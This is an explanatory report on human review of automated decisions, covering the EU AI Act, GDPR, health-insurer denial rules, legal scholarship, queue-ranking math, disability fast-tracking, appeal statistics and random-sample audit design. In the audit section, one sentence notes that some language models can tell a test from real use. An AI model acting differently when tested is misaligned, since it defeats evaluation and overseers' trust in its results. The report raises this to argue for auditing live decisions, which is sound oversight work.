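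The EU's AI Act regulates the system instead of giving each person a right to a human decision. Providers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The act also requires appropriate accuracy, so a provider can't offer accuracy as a substitute for oversight.

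High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and assessing creditworthiness, but the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. That exclusion would probably cover a bank's dispute model. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, for uses such as benefits and credit, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

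| Rule | What triggers the human step | What the person must do | Only for adverse decisions? | Does high accuracy remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | The insurer expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary | Review the request before the decision, as a qualified clinician | Yes | No |
| California's SB 1120 | An insurer would deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | Decide after considering the patient's own history and circumstances | Yes | No |
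| WISeR | A reviewing company would refuse payment | Make the refusal, as a licensed clinician | Yes | No |
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision is solely automated | Intervene on request, if the company relies on a contract or consent | No | No |
| UK 2025 act | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request | No | No |
| California's privacy rules | Software replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Hear an appeal, if the business doesn't offer an opt-out | No | Partly, for some decisions about jobs and education |
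| EU AI Act | An organisation uses a high-risk system | Monitor the system and be able to override it | No | No |

### Why some rules cover only refusals

Like Regulation E, the three health insurance rules restrict only adverse decisions, and for much the same reason. Insurers already have a strong incentive to watch for bad approvals, so the law can focus on bad refusals. This works when approving one person's request doesn't mean refusing someone else's.

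Hiring is different because accepting some applicants shuts out the others. If 500 people apply for 100 jobs and a model automatically accepts the best 100, the other 400 lose their chance even though no software formally rejected them. A law that restricted only refusals would not cover this, which is a good reason for data protection rules to cover both favourable and unfavourable decisions. In practice, though, those rules too mostly help people who were turned down, because people who get the loan or the job rarely ask for a human to reconsider.

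Requiring human review only for refusals can also harm people who aren't party to the decision. For example, an insurer that approves useless tests may raise everyone's premiums. This is essentially Muney's defence of PxDx. That argument justifies some check on approvals, but it doesn't justify refusing claims that nobody has examined.

### What makes involvement meaningful

Under European regulators' influential guidance on the GDPR, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A company can't escape Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's results without influencing them. California's privacy rules similarly require the person to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Under the UK act, an organisation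 must also consider how far it reached a decision through *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

By these standards, the Cigna doctors in ProPublica's account had authority and medical training but didn't look at the information. If the account of the 1% target is right, UnitedHealth's staff may have had the information but not the authority.

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. The experiments on automation bias found that a reviewer can have training, authority and the complete file and still agree with a wrong answer on the screen. Regulators would learn little from how often reviewers disagree with the model, because even a perfect reviewer would seldom overrule a model that is usually right. A regulator can easily condemn an average review time of 1.2 seconds, but if the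 average were four minutes, it would probably need test cases with planted errors to find out whether reviewers were catching mistakes.

### Citron on rules hidden in software

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should guarantee a human decision. Danielle Citron began much of the modern debate with *Technological Due Process* (2008), which argues that automation blurs the line between making a rule and applying it. Programmers who turn a policy into code have to interpret it, and they can change it without anyone noticing. Citron found that programmers had introduced more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. A hearing might correct one person's case, but the code would still apply the same error to everyone else.

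In a later example, Michigan's MiDAS was in effect programmed to treat people who missed a deadline as having committed fraud, a rule no legislature had adopted. Citron's remedies include public testing of the software and an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearing officers would also have to explain how far they relied on the computer, and agencies would avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

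A defender of automation can accept most of this and still reject a right to a human decision, because code that people can inspect and test may apply a benefit rule more faithfully than 500 caseworkers who each remember the manual slightly differently. This argument is more convincing for code that follows written rules than for a model that learns from examples. The model's errors may not come from a line where a programmer misread the statute, so an audit trail would reveal less about why it went wrong.

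### The case for automated adjudication

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing American law can accommodate government use of machine learning, including for decisions about individuals, if agencies use it responsibly. If an agency shows that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than its officials at lower cost, two of the three *Mathews* factors favour the algorithm. They also point out that designers have to state the system's goal mathematically, so people still choose that goal, perhaps more explicitly than when an agency gives its staff a vague instruction.

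Automated decisions could prevent many wrongful refusals. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8% of valid claims and a model wrongly refuses 3%. Among 10,000 people with valid claims, requiring a human decision would then lead to 500 more wrongful refusals. Anyone who defends a general right to a human decision has to explain why those 500 people should be wrongly refused.

The best reply is that agencies rarely have such figures. To get them, an agency has to know the right answers and test the model and the officials on the same kinds of case. It also needs a goal it can state in numbers, and Michigan's agency had no way to measure whether a claimant had meant to deceive it. Where an agency can meet these conditions, as in calculating an overpayment, Coglianese and Lehr have the stronger argument.

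### A right to a good machine instead?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers whether such a right could be justified by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, or harm to wider society. Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right to a human decision, and proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to include concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination.

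Much of the argument's force comes from comparing machines with real officials. Officials also judge people by type, and they can't always give the true reasons for their decisions. A caseworker who distrusts a claimant because of her accent may sincerely cite a missing form as the reason. An agency can at least rerun a model with one fact changed to see whether the answer changes, but it can't do the same with the caseworker's memory of the decision.

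One objection is that a system can meet a calibration standard, even within every listed group, and still fail someone with an unusual problem. A human reviewer can ask that person a question the designers didn't foresee. Huq's supporters could answer that a capable language model can ask such questions too. That makes the objection weaker than it was in 2020, but an agency would have to test whether the model asks the right questions and changes its answer when it should.

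A calibration standard is also hard for a claimant to enforce, because she sees only her own case and can't measure the system's calibration from it. A right to a human decision can be nearly as hard to enforce. Patients couldn't have known from a doctor's signature that Cigna's average review took 1.2 seconds. Randall Rentsch, one of the remaining Cigna plaintiffs, says he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's article, although his complaint also says that his denial letter mentioned it.

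### The right to answer back

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge an automated decision after it is made and have mistakes corrected. The claimant often has information that the system lacks, such as that a thief watched her enter her PIN. Being able to challenge the decision also treats her as someone whose account matters, and it makes the organisation justify the decision. Kaminski and Urban criticise American proposals that rely only on system-wide measures such as audits, because these can leave individuals with no way to correct decisions about them.

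A real right to contest requires notice, reasons and someone or something able to change the result. Sending a customer's objection back to the same model with the same data would be almost useless, because the model would probably repeat its mistake. The second review has to consider what the customer has added.

The main weakness of a right to contest a decision is that many people won't use it. They may not understand the letter, have time to reply or believe that a reply will help, and the people with the least money may be the least able to pursue a complaint. An organisation could also make careless first decisions and point to the appeal as its safeguard. The right therefore works better alongside standards for the first decision than in place of them, especially when someone would lose money for rent or medical care while waiting for an appeal.

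These scholars would disagree most about a case that no court has yet decided. Suppose an agency has tested its model thoroughly, and the model reads everything the claimant sends and changes its answer when she corrects a fact, but no person is involved at any stage. Under Huq's argument, this could be enough. Kaminski and Urban might object less than expected, since the claimant can contest the result. Citron would probably accept it for a question with a clear rule but not for one that needs discretion. Medicare Advantage rules and California's SB 1120 would still forbid refusing medical care this way.

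One reason to keep a human reviewer anyway is that a person can see when applying a rule would be absurd and take responsibility for departing from it, but people don't always do this. After PxDx led Cigna to refuse payment for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, he appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect a deficiency and did. Cigna paid only after an outside doctor read his medical record and decided the test had been necessary.

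## When does a low place in the queue amount to no review?

Cigna refused Nick van Terheyden's claim, which gave him a decision to contest. A customer whose claim stays at the bottom of a queue gets no letter and has no decision to appeal. Many rules on human review apply only to refusals, so a model that never denies anything can still keep people from a review they are owed if it always ranks other claims above theirs.

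When a bank postpones the review of a claim rather than skipping it, the harm depends on how long the customer waits and what she loses in the meantime, as well as on how often the model is wrong. If she loses her flat before the reviewer opens the file, even a perfect review comes too late to help her. The desk's basic $60 cost for a referral was the same whether staff looked at the claim that afternoon or three months later.

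### What ranking does to waiting times

Suppose staff can handle 100 claims a day and 95 arrive. The model ranks 60 as high priority and 35 as low. Staff finish any claim they have started, then take a high-priority claim if one is waiting. Let ρ be the share of staff time that all the claims take up, here 0.95, and ρ_H the share that high-priority claims take up, here 0.60. Let W₀ be the average time a new claim waits for staff to finish the one they are working on. The average waits before a review starts are:

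- First come, first served: W₀ / (1 − ρ)
- High priority: W₀ / (1 − ρ_H)
- Low priority: W₀ / [(1 − ρ_H) × (1 − ρ)]

These formulas assume that claims arrive at random, that both kinds take equally long to review on average, and that the team works like one very fast reviewer. The low-priority formula contains both terms because a low-priority claim waits for the claims already ahead of it and for high-priority claims that arrive later and overtake it.

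With the usual textbook assumption about how much review times vary (an exponential distribution), W₀ is a little under five minutes of an eight-hour day:

| Order of work | Average wait |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 91 minutes |
| High priority | 11 minutes |
| Low priority | 228 minutes |

Low-priority claims wait 2.5 times as long as they would under first come, first served, and 20 times as long as high-priority claims. The first ratio depends only on the share of staff time that high-priority claims take up. The second depends on how busy staff are overall, and would be 100 if they were busy 99% of the time.

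Ranking doesn't give staff any more time. The 60 high-priority customers each wait about 80 minutes less and the 35 others each wait about 137 minutes more, so total waiting time stays about the same. Ranking is still worthwhile if the first group suffers more from waiting. Even the low-priority customers wait less than half a day on average, which can't reasonably be called a denial of review.

### When more claims arrive than staff can review

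Suppose arrivals rise to 110 claims a day, 75 of them high priority and 35 low. Staff review all 75 high-priority claims and have time for 25 of the low-priority ones, so the low-priority backlog grows by ten claims a day. After 100 working days it holds 1,000 claims, and a new low-priority claim will wait 40 working days. After 250 working days, the wait is 100 working days. High-priority claims still wait only about 19 minutes on average, so a manager who watches that figure will see almost nothing wrong.

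If staff take the oldest low-priority claim first, each one is eventually reviewed. But if they always take the highest-scoring claim, new claims with higher scores keep moving ahead of the old ones, and roughly the bottom 10 of every 110 are never reviewed. The desk has in effect adopted a cut-off score that nobody chose, and it rises with the workload. At 125 arrivals a day, the bottom fifth would go unreviewed.

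Real backlogs rarely grow forever, because people give up. Suppose 1% of the low-priority customers waiting drop their claims each day. The backlog then levels off at 1,000, when the ten people who leave each day offset the ten new arrivals staff can't review. The backlog looks stable, but 10 of every 35 low-priority customers, or 29%, leave without a review. The bank will probably record these claims as withdrawn, even though no person or model has denied them.

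### Safeguards and what they cost

One remedy is to let priority rise with age. The desk could treat each high-priority claim as if it had already waited five days, then take claims in order of total waiting time. A low-priority claim can then be overtaken only by claims that arrive within the next five days. For claims that arrive on day 100 of the overload, the waits are roughly:

| Order of work | High priority | Low priority |
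|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 10 days | 10 days |
| High priority always first | 19 minutes | 40 days |
| High priority with a five-day head start | 8 days | 14 days |

The head start rescues the low-priority customers, but urgent claims now wait more than a week. The backlog is 1,000 claims in every row.

A maximum wait has the same limitation. If the desk promises to review every claim within ten working days, then before long 35 low-priority claims a day reach the limit and go to the front. That leaves 65 reviews a day for 75 high-priority claims, so the high-priority backlog grows instead. The promise protects against an occasional long wait at a desk with enough staff. At an overloaded desk, it mainly helps managers see sooner that they need more reviewers or fewer claims.

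Reserving staff for low-priority claims guarantees that work on them never stops entirely, which matters if high-priority claims could fill the whole day. But a rigid division wastes time, because each team sometimes sits idle while the other has a queue. By the same kind of formula, splitting the desk on the 95-claim day into a team that can review 63 high-priority claims and another that can review 37 low-priority ones would leave the low-priority wait at about 227 minutes but raise the high-priority wait from 11 minutes to about 152. Reserved staff should therefore help with other claims when their own run out.

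Interim relief, such as provisional credit under Regulation E, reduces the harm of waiting without changing the queue. The institution bears the cost, since it may not recover the money from people whose claims turn out to be invalid. If a $400 claim has a 20% chance of being valid and the bank recovers half of the credits it reverses, the expected loss is $160, well over the $60 cost of a review. That gives the bank a reason to review the claim soon, which it wouldn't have if the customer bore all the harm of waiting.

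### How long may a hearing wait?

Constitutional law treats when someone gets a hearing as a separate question from whether they get one. John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. In June 1976 one of his horses finished second and then tested positive for a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim, but the state suspended his licence for 15 days. He could ask for a hearing, but the statute set no date for it and gave officials another 30 days after the hearing to decide.

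In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend a horse trainer before giving him a hearing, since it had probable cause. But the delay after the suspension violated due process, because a trainer was "as likely as not" to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The hearing therefore had to take place promptly. Likewise, a low place in the queue amounts to no review when the harm will be complete before the claim comes up, even if the wait is only two weeks.

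In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a much longer wait. A grand jury had charged the president of a small Iowa bank with making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which then suspended him. By law he could get a hearing within 30 days of asking and a decision within 60 days after that. The justices unanimously found that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. They considered factors similar to those in *Mathews*, namely how much the delay harms the person, why the government delayed, and how likely the interim decision was to be wrong.

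A well-tested model has some legal relevance because it bears on the likelihood of a mistake. An agency with good evidence that its interim decisions are nearly always right has a better case for a slower hearing. But in *Mallen* the reassurance came from a grand jury, an "independent body", and an agency's own fraud score isn't independent of the agency. *Barchi* helps the agency more, because the Court accepted a state expert's test result, though "untested and not beyond error", as grounds for a temporary suspension. Neither case lets a score replace the later hearing.

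The length of a delay settles little by itself. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Mallen* that it had earlier declined to call a nine-month delay unconstitutional in itself in *Loudermill*, a case about dismissed public employees. The Court recounted that the trial judge in *Loudermill* had excused the delay because of a crowded docket. Bank of America froze Candace Koole's benefit account for 77 days, which was shorter than the 90 days in *Mallen*, but the freeze followed her own report of a theft, and no grand jury had indicted her.

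### Why the Supreme Court refused to set deadlines

If individual delays can be unlawful, a court might order an agency to keep its queue short, as a judge in Vermont tried to do. Leon Day had lost his disability benefits, then waited 167 days for the agency to reconsider and another 173 for a hearing. In a sample of 77 Vermont cases, 27 reconsiderations had taken more than 90 days, and the judge blamed agency inefficiency for all 27. The judge ordered the government to finish reconsiderations within 90 days and hold hearings within another 90, and to pay interim benefits if it missed a deadline.

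In *Heckler v. Day* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the order by five votes to four. The government hadn't disputed that claimants were entitled to a hearing within a reasonable time. But Congress had considered fixed deadlines for disability appeals almost every year since 1975 and had always refused to set them, largely because it feared that hurried officials would make worse decisions. That fear is reasonable, because a deadline without new staff encourages officials to spend less time on each case. For example, a team that handles 100 cases a day can handle 110 if it spends 9% less time on each.

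Justice Marshall argued in dissent that the order was much less strict than the majority implied. It had nine exceptions and set no deadline for decisions after a hearing, and the government already had a policy of holding hearings within 90 days. The government could also recover interim benefits from claimants who lost. These points strongly support the order's design but are weaker evidence of what Congress wanted.

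The ruling rested on the Social Security Act, and the lower court had not ruled on the due process claim. The justices left judges free to help individuals whose hearings take unreasonably long. On remand, according to *Barnett v. Bowen*, the trial judge withdrew the 90-day deadlines. But individual relief does little to fix a bad ranking system. An order for one claimant moves her ahead of other people, who then move down the queue. People at the bottom of a ranked queue also may not know that a model put them there.

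### What a statutory clock changes

Congress sets deadlines for some claims. In *Day*, the Court pointed to Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with low incomes. Most disputes over that benefit must be decided within 90 days of a hearing request, but disputes about disability are exempt. An agency has wide freedom to rank claims that have no deadline, as long as waits stay reasonable, but its ranking can't push other claims past their deadlines. A sensible agency would therefore order claims by due date and use the model's score to choose among those with time to spare.

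At the overloaded dispute desk, low-priority claims that arrive after about day 25 would miss Regulation E's 10-business-day deadline, and those after about day 80 would miss even the 45-day limit. The bank couldn't defend the missed deadlines by showing that the model had ranked the claims accurately. It would have to hire reviewers or pay about ten more claims a day without investigating them.

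It also matters what happens when the deadline passes. Under Regulation E, the customer generally gets provisional credit, but under a former Illinois rule, the claimant lost the claim. Laverne Logan, a shipping clerk, complained to a state commission that his employer had fired him because of his short leg. The commission had 120 days to hold a conference on the case but scheduled it five days late, apparently by accident, and the state's highest court ruled that Logan had therefore lost his claim. In *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the claim was property and that the state couldn't destroy it through its own delay without considering its merits. Under a rule like the one in Illinois, a claim that a model ranked too low to be reached before the deadline would be lost without review.

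### Quick Disability Determinations

The Social Security Administration uses ranking well in Quick Disability Determinations (QDD), its fast route for disability claims. The agency tried QDD in the Boston region in 2006 and has used it nationwide since February 2008. QDD favours claims that are both likely to succeed and easy to document. This makes sense because delay does most harm to people who are owed money, and an easy case holds up the others for less time.

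According to the Social Security Administration's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), the model runs when a local office sends an application to the state agency that will decide it. It gives each claim a score between 0.0001 and 0.9999, using only what the office recorded electronically from the application. Claims that score above a threshold go to an experienced examiner within one working day.

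The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012) found that each state office at first had its own threshold, set partly by how much work it could take on. In May 2010 the agency fast-tracked 8,946 claims, while 3,692 others with scores in the same range went into the ordinary queue. Two equally strong applicants in different states could wait very different times because one office was busier. The agency introduced uniform national thresholds in December 2011 but keeps them secret.

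Capacity still influences the cut-off. Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, report that the agency has aimed since fiscal 2015 to pick 6.5% of claims. They give these figures for the first and last years they studied:

| Fiscal year | Claims picked | Share of all claims | Median days, picked | Median days, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 164,693 | 6.3% | 14 | 85 |
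| 2020 | 148,102 | 7.1% | 13 | 100 |

Speed matters a great deal to these applicants. Among adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and were approved, 32.1% of those the model had picked died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the rest.

Being picked doesn't guarantee approval. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009) checked 575 picked claims from 2008 and found that 537, or 93%, were approved. The model picked about 3% of claims then and picks more than twice that share now, so the approval rate may have fallen.

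The audit also found that applicants with a high chance of approval do not always benefit from a faster decision. Disability insurance has a waiting period before payments can begin, and 123 of the 537 successful applicants were still in it when they were approved. The inspector general had wanted the agency to favour people who could be paid immediately, but the agency declined, citing cost and policy.

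### What happens to the applicants who aren't picked?

Claims that aren't picked join the ordinary queue, and a low score doesn't count against them when an examiner reaches them. The programme probably delays them a little. In fiscal 2020, picked claims took 27 days on average and the others took 113, for an overall average of about 107. If ranking only shifts waiting time from one group to the other, as in the two-class queue, it made the others wait about six days longer. That estimate is probably too high, because claims with easy evidence would have finished sooner anyway.

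The delay for everyone else is small because the high-priority group is small. The dispute desk's other customers waited 2.5 times as long when 60% of the work was in the high-priority group. With only 7% of the work in that group, the same formula gives an increase of about 8%.

Staffing has mattered far more. An inspector general's report summarised in NOSSCR's *SSA's OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025) found that average processing time at the state agencies rose from 121 days in fiscal 2019 to 219 in fiscal 2023, as they lost examiners and other key staff. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) reports that pending claims have since fallen, from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000 in March 2026. NTD's *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes* (2026) put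 the number at 853,000 in May.

Priority labels don't always work. Government Executive (2024) describes a review of 180 applications that could qualify for some kind of priority, including QDD. A small share faced unnecessary delays. And because the model uses only the application, it may miss a seriously ill person who describes her condition badly or whose records are scattered among several clinics. An examiner will still review her case, but she may need the money as urgently as anyone the model selected.

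## How can anyone tell whether the skipped cases were decided correctly?

An examiner eventually decides every disability claim, whatever score the model gives it, so the Social Security Administration can compare the scores with the results. A bank's dispute desk can't make that comparison for claims it lets its model decide. Once staff stop investigating the claims that the model rates 97% likely to be false, the bank can't tell whether 3% or 30% of them were valid.

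### How the answers disappear

An institution learns the right answer only for some cases, and its own decisions determine which ones. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from consulting for a small-loans company. Repayment records showed which of the loan officers' approvals had been mistakes, but nobody could know whether the people they refused would have repaid. So the company could test a model's decisions to refuse loans the officers had approved, but not its decisions to approve loans they had refused.

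Suppose a model would approve 600 applicants. Officers approved 500 of them, of whom 25 defaulted, and refused the other 100. If all 100 would have repaid, the model's default rate is 4%. If none would have, it is 21%. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow that range. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that can narrow it while people still make every decision. In a trial, applicants are randomly assigned to different ways of deciding, such as a strict and a lenient set of lending rules, because each reveals some outcomes that the other would hide.

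Filling the gap from the bank's old investigations is risky, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. If people always treat a certain kind of case the same way, and that treatment hides the true answer, such cases never appear in the data and a model can only extrapolate to them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of which to examine must be unrelated to the right answer, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being examined. A desk that never examines its confident cases breaks the second assumption.

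### What appeals reveal

Institutions often treat appeals as their check on wrong denials. Medicare Advantage has unusually good data on appeals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

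Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the unknown error rate among denials that nobody appeals. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one confirms a correct denial, then:

overall error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

If all the unappealed denials were right, u is zero and the overall error rate is 9%, or about 380,000 denials. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the overall rate is 81%, or about 3.3 million denials. The rate could exceed 81% if the unappealed denials were wrong more often than the appealed ones.

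The range also varies by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises federal figures on care after a hospital stay, from which the last two columns follow:

| Type of request | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Error rate if unappealed denials were all right | Error rate if they were as bad as appealed ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
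| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 81% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 95% |

The nursing figures come from June 2024. According to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, naviHealth handled half of the nursing requests. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97% of them.

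A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. The doctor may have supplied a missing document. KFF also suggests that an insurer may reverse a denial to keep the case from reaching an independent reviewer, since losing there would hurt the plan's public quality rating. A failed appeal doesn't prove the denial was right either, because the insurer decides the first appeal.

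Newer figures are less useful for this purpose. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 six large insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. But insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, and without that number nobody can calculate what share of all denials were overturned.

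People with good cases don't always appeal, so the lack of an appeal doesn't show that a decision was correct. In Michigan, the agency later reversed most of the MiDAS fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The lawyers in *Mathews* disagreed about the same issue when they argued over whether to calculate the reversal rate from appealed decisions or from all decisions.

### What a random sample found

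Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred cases can answer much of this question. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined 247 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It estimated that 13.3% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval, 8.9% to 19.3%). Appeal figures for 2019 alone were consistent with any rate from about 6% to more than 80%.

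The inspector general also estimated that insurers reversed only about a fifth of the wrong denials within three months. These reversals made up 2.8% of all denials. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that someone had appealed, but appeals revealed only a small part of the problem.

The study's reviewers could see the insurer's reasons for each denial, which may have swayed them. The procedure also made it harder to find an error than to confirm a denial, because one doctor could uphold a denial on medical grounds by judging the care unnecessary, while a panel of three had to agree that the care was necessary. Both features probably lower the estimate. On the other hand, the inspector general couldn't say that every one of these denials broke the rules, because federal guidance was unclear about when insurers could apply their own stricter criteria.

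### Designing an audit

A bank can build the same kind of check into its daily work. Software picks automatic decisions at random, and investigators redo them from scratch. The bank should pick the cases before it acts on a denial, while camera footage still exists and the customer can still be spared the loss.

Staff should also check cases that look suspicious, but they can't use those cases to estimate the error rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of how well AI developers understand their own work. It gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine but recommends choosing some of it at random or by stratified sampling, so that they can track trends. Some language models can tell a test from real use, which makes test results less reliable and is another reason to sample live decisions.

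The investigators shouldn't know what the model decided. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) sets out a procedure for checking labels that an AI has assigned to text records. Two readers separately judge each record, in shuffled order and without seeing the label, and support their answers with exact quotations. They settle disagreements by a written rule and mark a record undetermined if it doesn't contain the answer. One of the readers is a language model, but a bank would do better with two people, since a second model may share the first one's mistakes. Because the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, it should count a denial as wrongful if the investigators can't tell whether the customer did.

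Payments and denials need separate samples. If the desk pays 6,000 claims automatically and denies 100, a random sample of 299 decisions will contain about five denials, too few to estimate how often denials are wrong. New customers, people who don't speak English well, and any other group the model might serve badly also need their own samples.

Finally, the bank should write down before the audit what result will stop the automation. For example, it could commit to suspending automatic denials on the day an audit finds more wrongful denials than the limit allows, sending those claims to staff, and rechecking every denial since the last satisfactory audit. Without such a rule, managers who find three wrongful denials will be tempted to dismiss them as unusual.

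### Why 299 cases?

Suppose the bank wants evidence that fewer than 1% of its automatic denials are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, a randomly chosen denial would have a 99% chance of being right, and n of them would all be right with probability 0.99ⁿ. The bank needs n large enough that such a lucky result would happen at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

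Rounding up gives 299. If the true error rate were above 1%, a sample of this size with no errors would be even less likely. So if 299 randomly chosen denials contain no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The *rule of three* approximates the 95% upper limit on the error rate as 3/n when a sample of n denials contains no errors. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of denials, so 299 is enough whether the bank has issued 10,000 or ten million.

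A single error changes the result considerably:

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate from a sample of 299 | Sample needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

The bank has to choose its row in advance. Suppose it checks 299 denials, finds one error, and then checks another 174, hoping to find no more. This gives a system with a 1% error rate two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

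Good systems will also often fail this test. A model with a 0.5% error rate, half the limit, has just a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A bank that expects a few errors should plan a larger sample from the start.

All of this assumes that the investigators recognise every wrongful denial they review. If they miss half of them, a clean sample of 299 supports an error rate below 2% instead of 1%. The bank can use seeded test cases to estimate how many they miss.

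With ten groups of customers, a single sample of 299 would contain about 30 people from each if the groups were the same size. Finding no errors in 30 denials supports only the claim that a group's error rate is below 9.5%. To support a rate below 1% in every group, the bank needs ten samples of 299, or 2,990 reviews, which cost about $120,000 at $40 each and twice that with two investigators. Even then, if all ten groups had a 1% error rate, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one group's sample contained no errors by luck. To keep that chance to 5%, the bank needs to review 528 cases per group.

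*Who Is the Regression About?* describes a way to estimate an overall error rate with a smaller sample. It starts with a pilot of 150 to 300 records, then takes more of the second sample from groups that are large or where errors seem common. It still samples groups in which the pilot found no errors, because finding none in 60 records is compatible with an error rate of about 5%. But a bank that wants to show a rate below 1% in *each* group can't reduce its sample much this way.

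### Watching for change

An audit covers claims the bank has already received, and fraudsters may change their methods the following week. Leitão and colleagues add that reviewers may change how they work in response to the system assigning their cases. The bank therefore has to keep sampling. But if it ran a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

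*Sequential monitoring* avoids this by combining the evidence as it arrives. Say the bank accepts a 1% error rate and wants to detect a rise to 5%. It starts a running score at 1 and updates it after each audited denial:

- If the denial was wrong, it multiplies the score by 5, because an error is five times as likely at a 5% rate as at 1%.
- If the denial was right, it multiplies the score by 0.96, which is 0.95/0.99.
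- If the score reaches 20, it suspends automatic denials.

If the true error rate stays at or below 1%, the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the bank keeps checking. Three errors in the first 47 denials would stop the system.

This version is slow to detect a change after a long good period. After 300 correct denials the score is about 0.000004, and it would take many errors to bring it back up. The usual remedy is never to let the score fall below 1, so that past successes can't offset new failures. A jump to a 5% error rate then stops the system after fewer than 100 audited denials on average, or within two working weeks if the bank audits ten a day. But even a sound system will eventually have an unlucky run and set off the alarm. The bank can make false alarms rarer by suspending at a higher score, but it will then take longer to detect a real problem.

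### Documents that no lawyer reads

American litigation has relied on this kind of sampling for more than a decade. Before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, a process called *discovery*. Lawyers used to find them by reading everything or searching for keywords. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and software learns from those labels to rank the rest. Nobody reads the lowest-ranked documents.

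*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012) appears to be the first judicial opinion to approve the method. Five women had sued an advertising group for sex discrimination, and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted the software but disagreed about how to use it. To train it, senior lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 emails and others from keyword searches. They would then check at least 500 documents in each of seven rounds of training. At the end, they would read a random 2,399 of the documents the software had discarded, to check whether it had missed anything important. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document in these checks, including irrelevant ones, unless it was legally privileged.

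Peck refused to let MSL decide in advance to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, a plan MSL expected to cost $200,000. The right place to stop would depend on how many relevant documents ranked below that cutoff.

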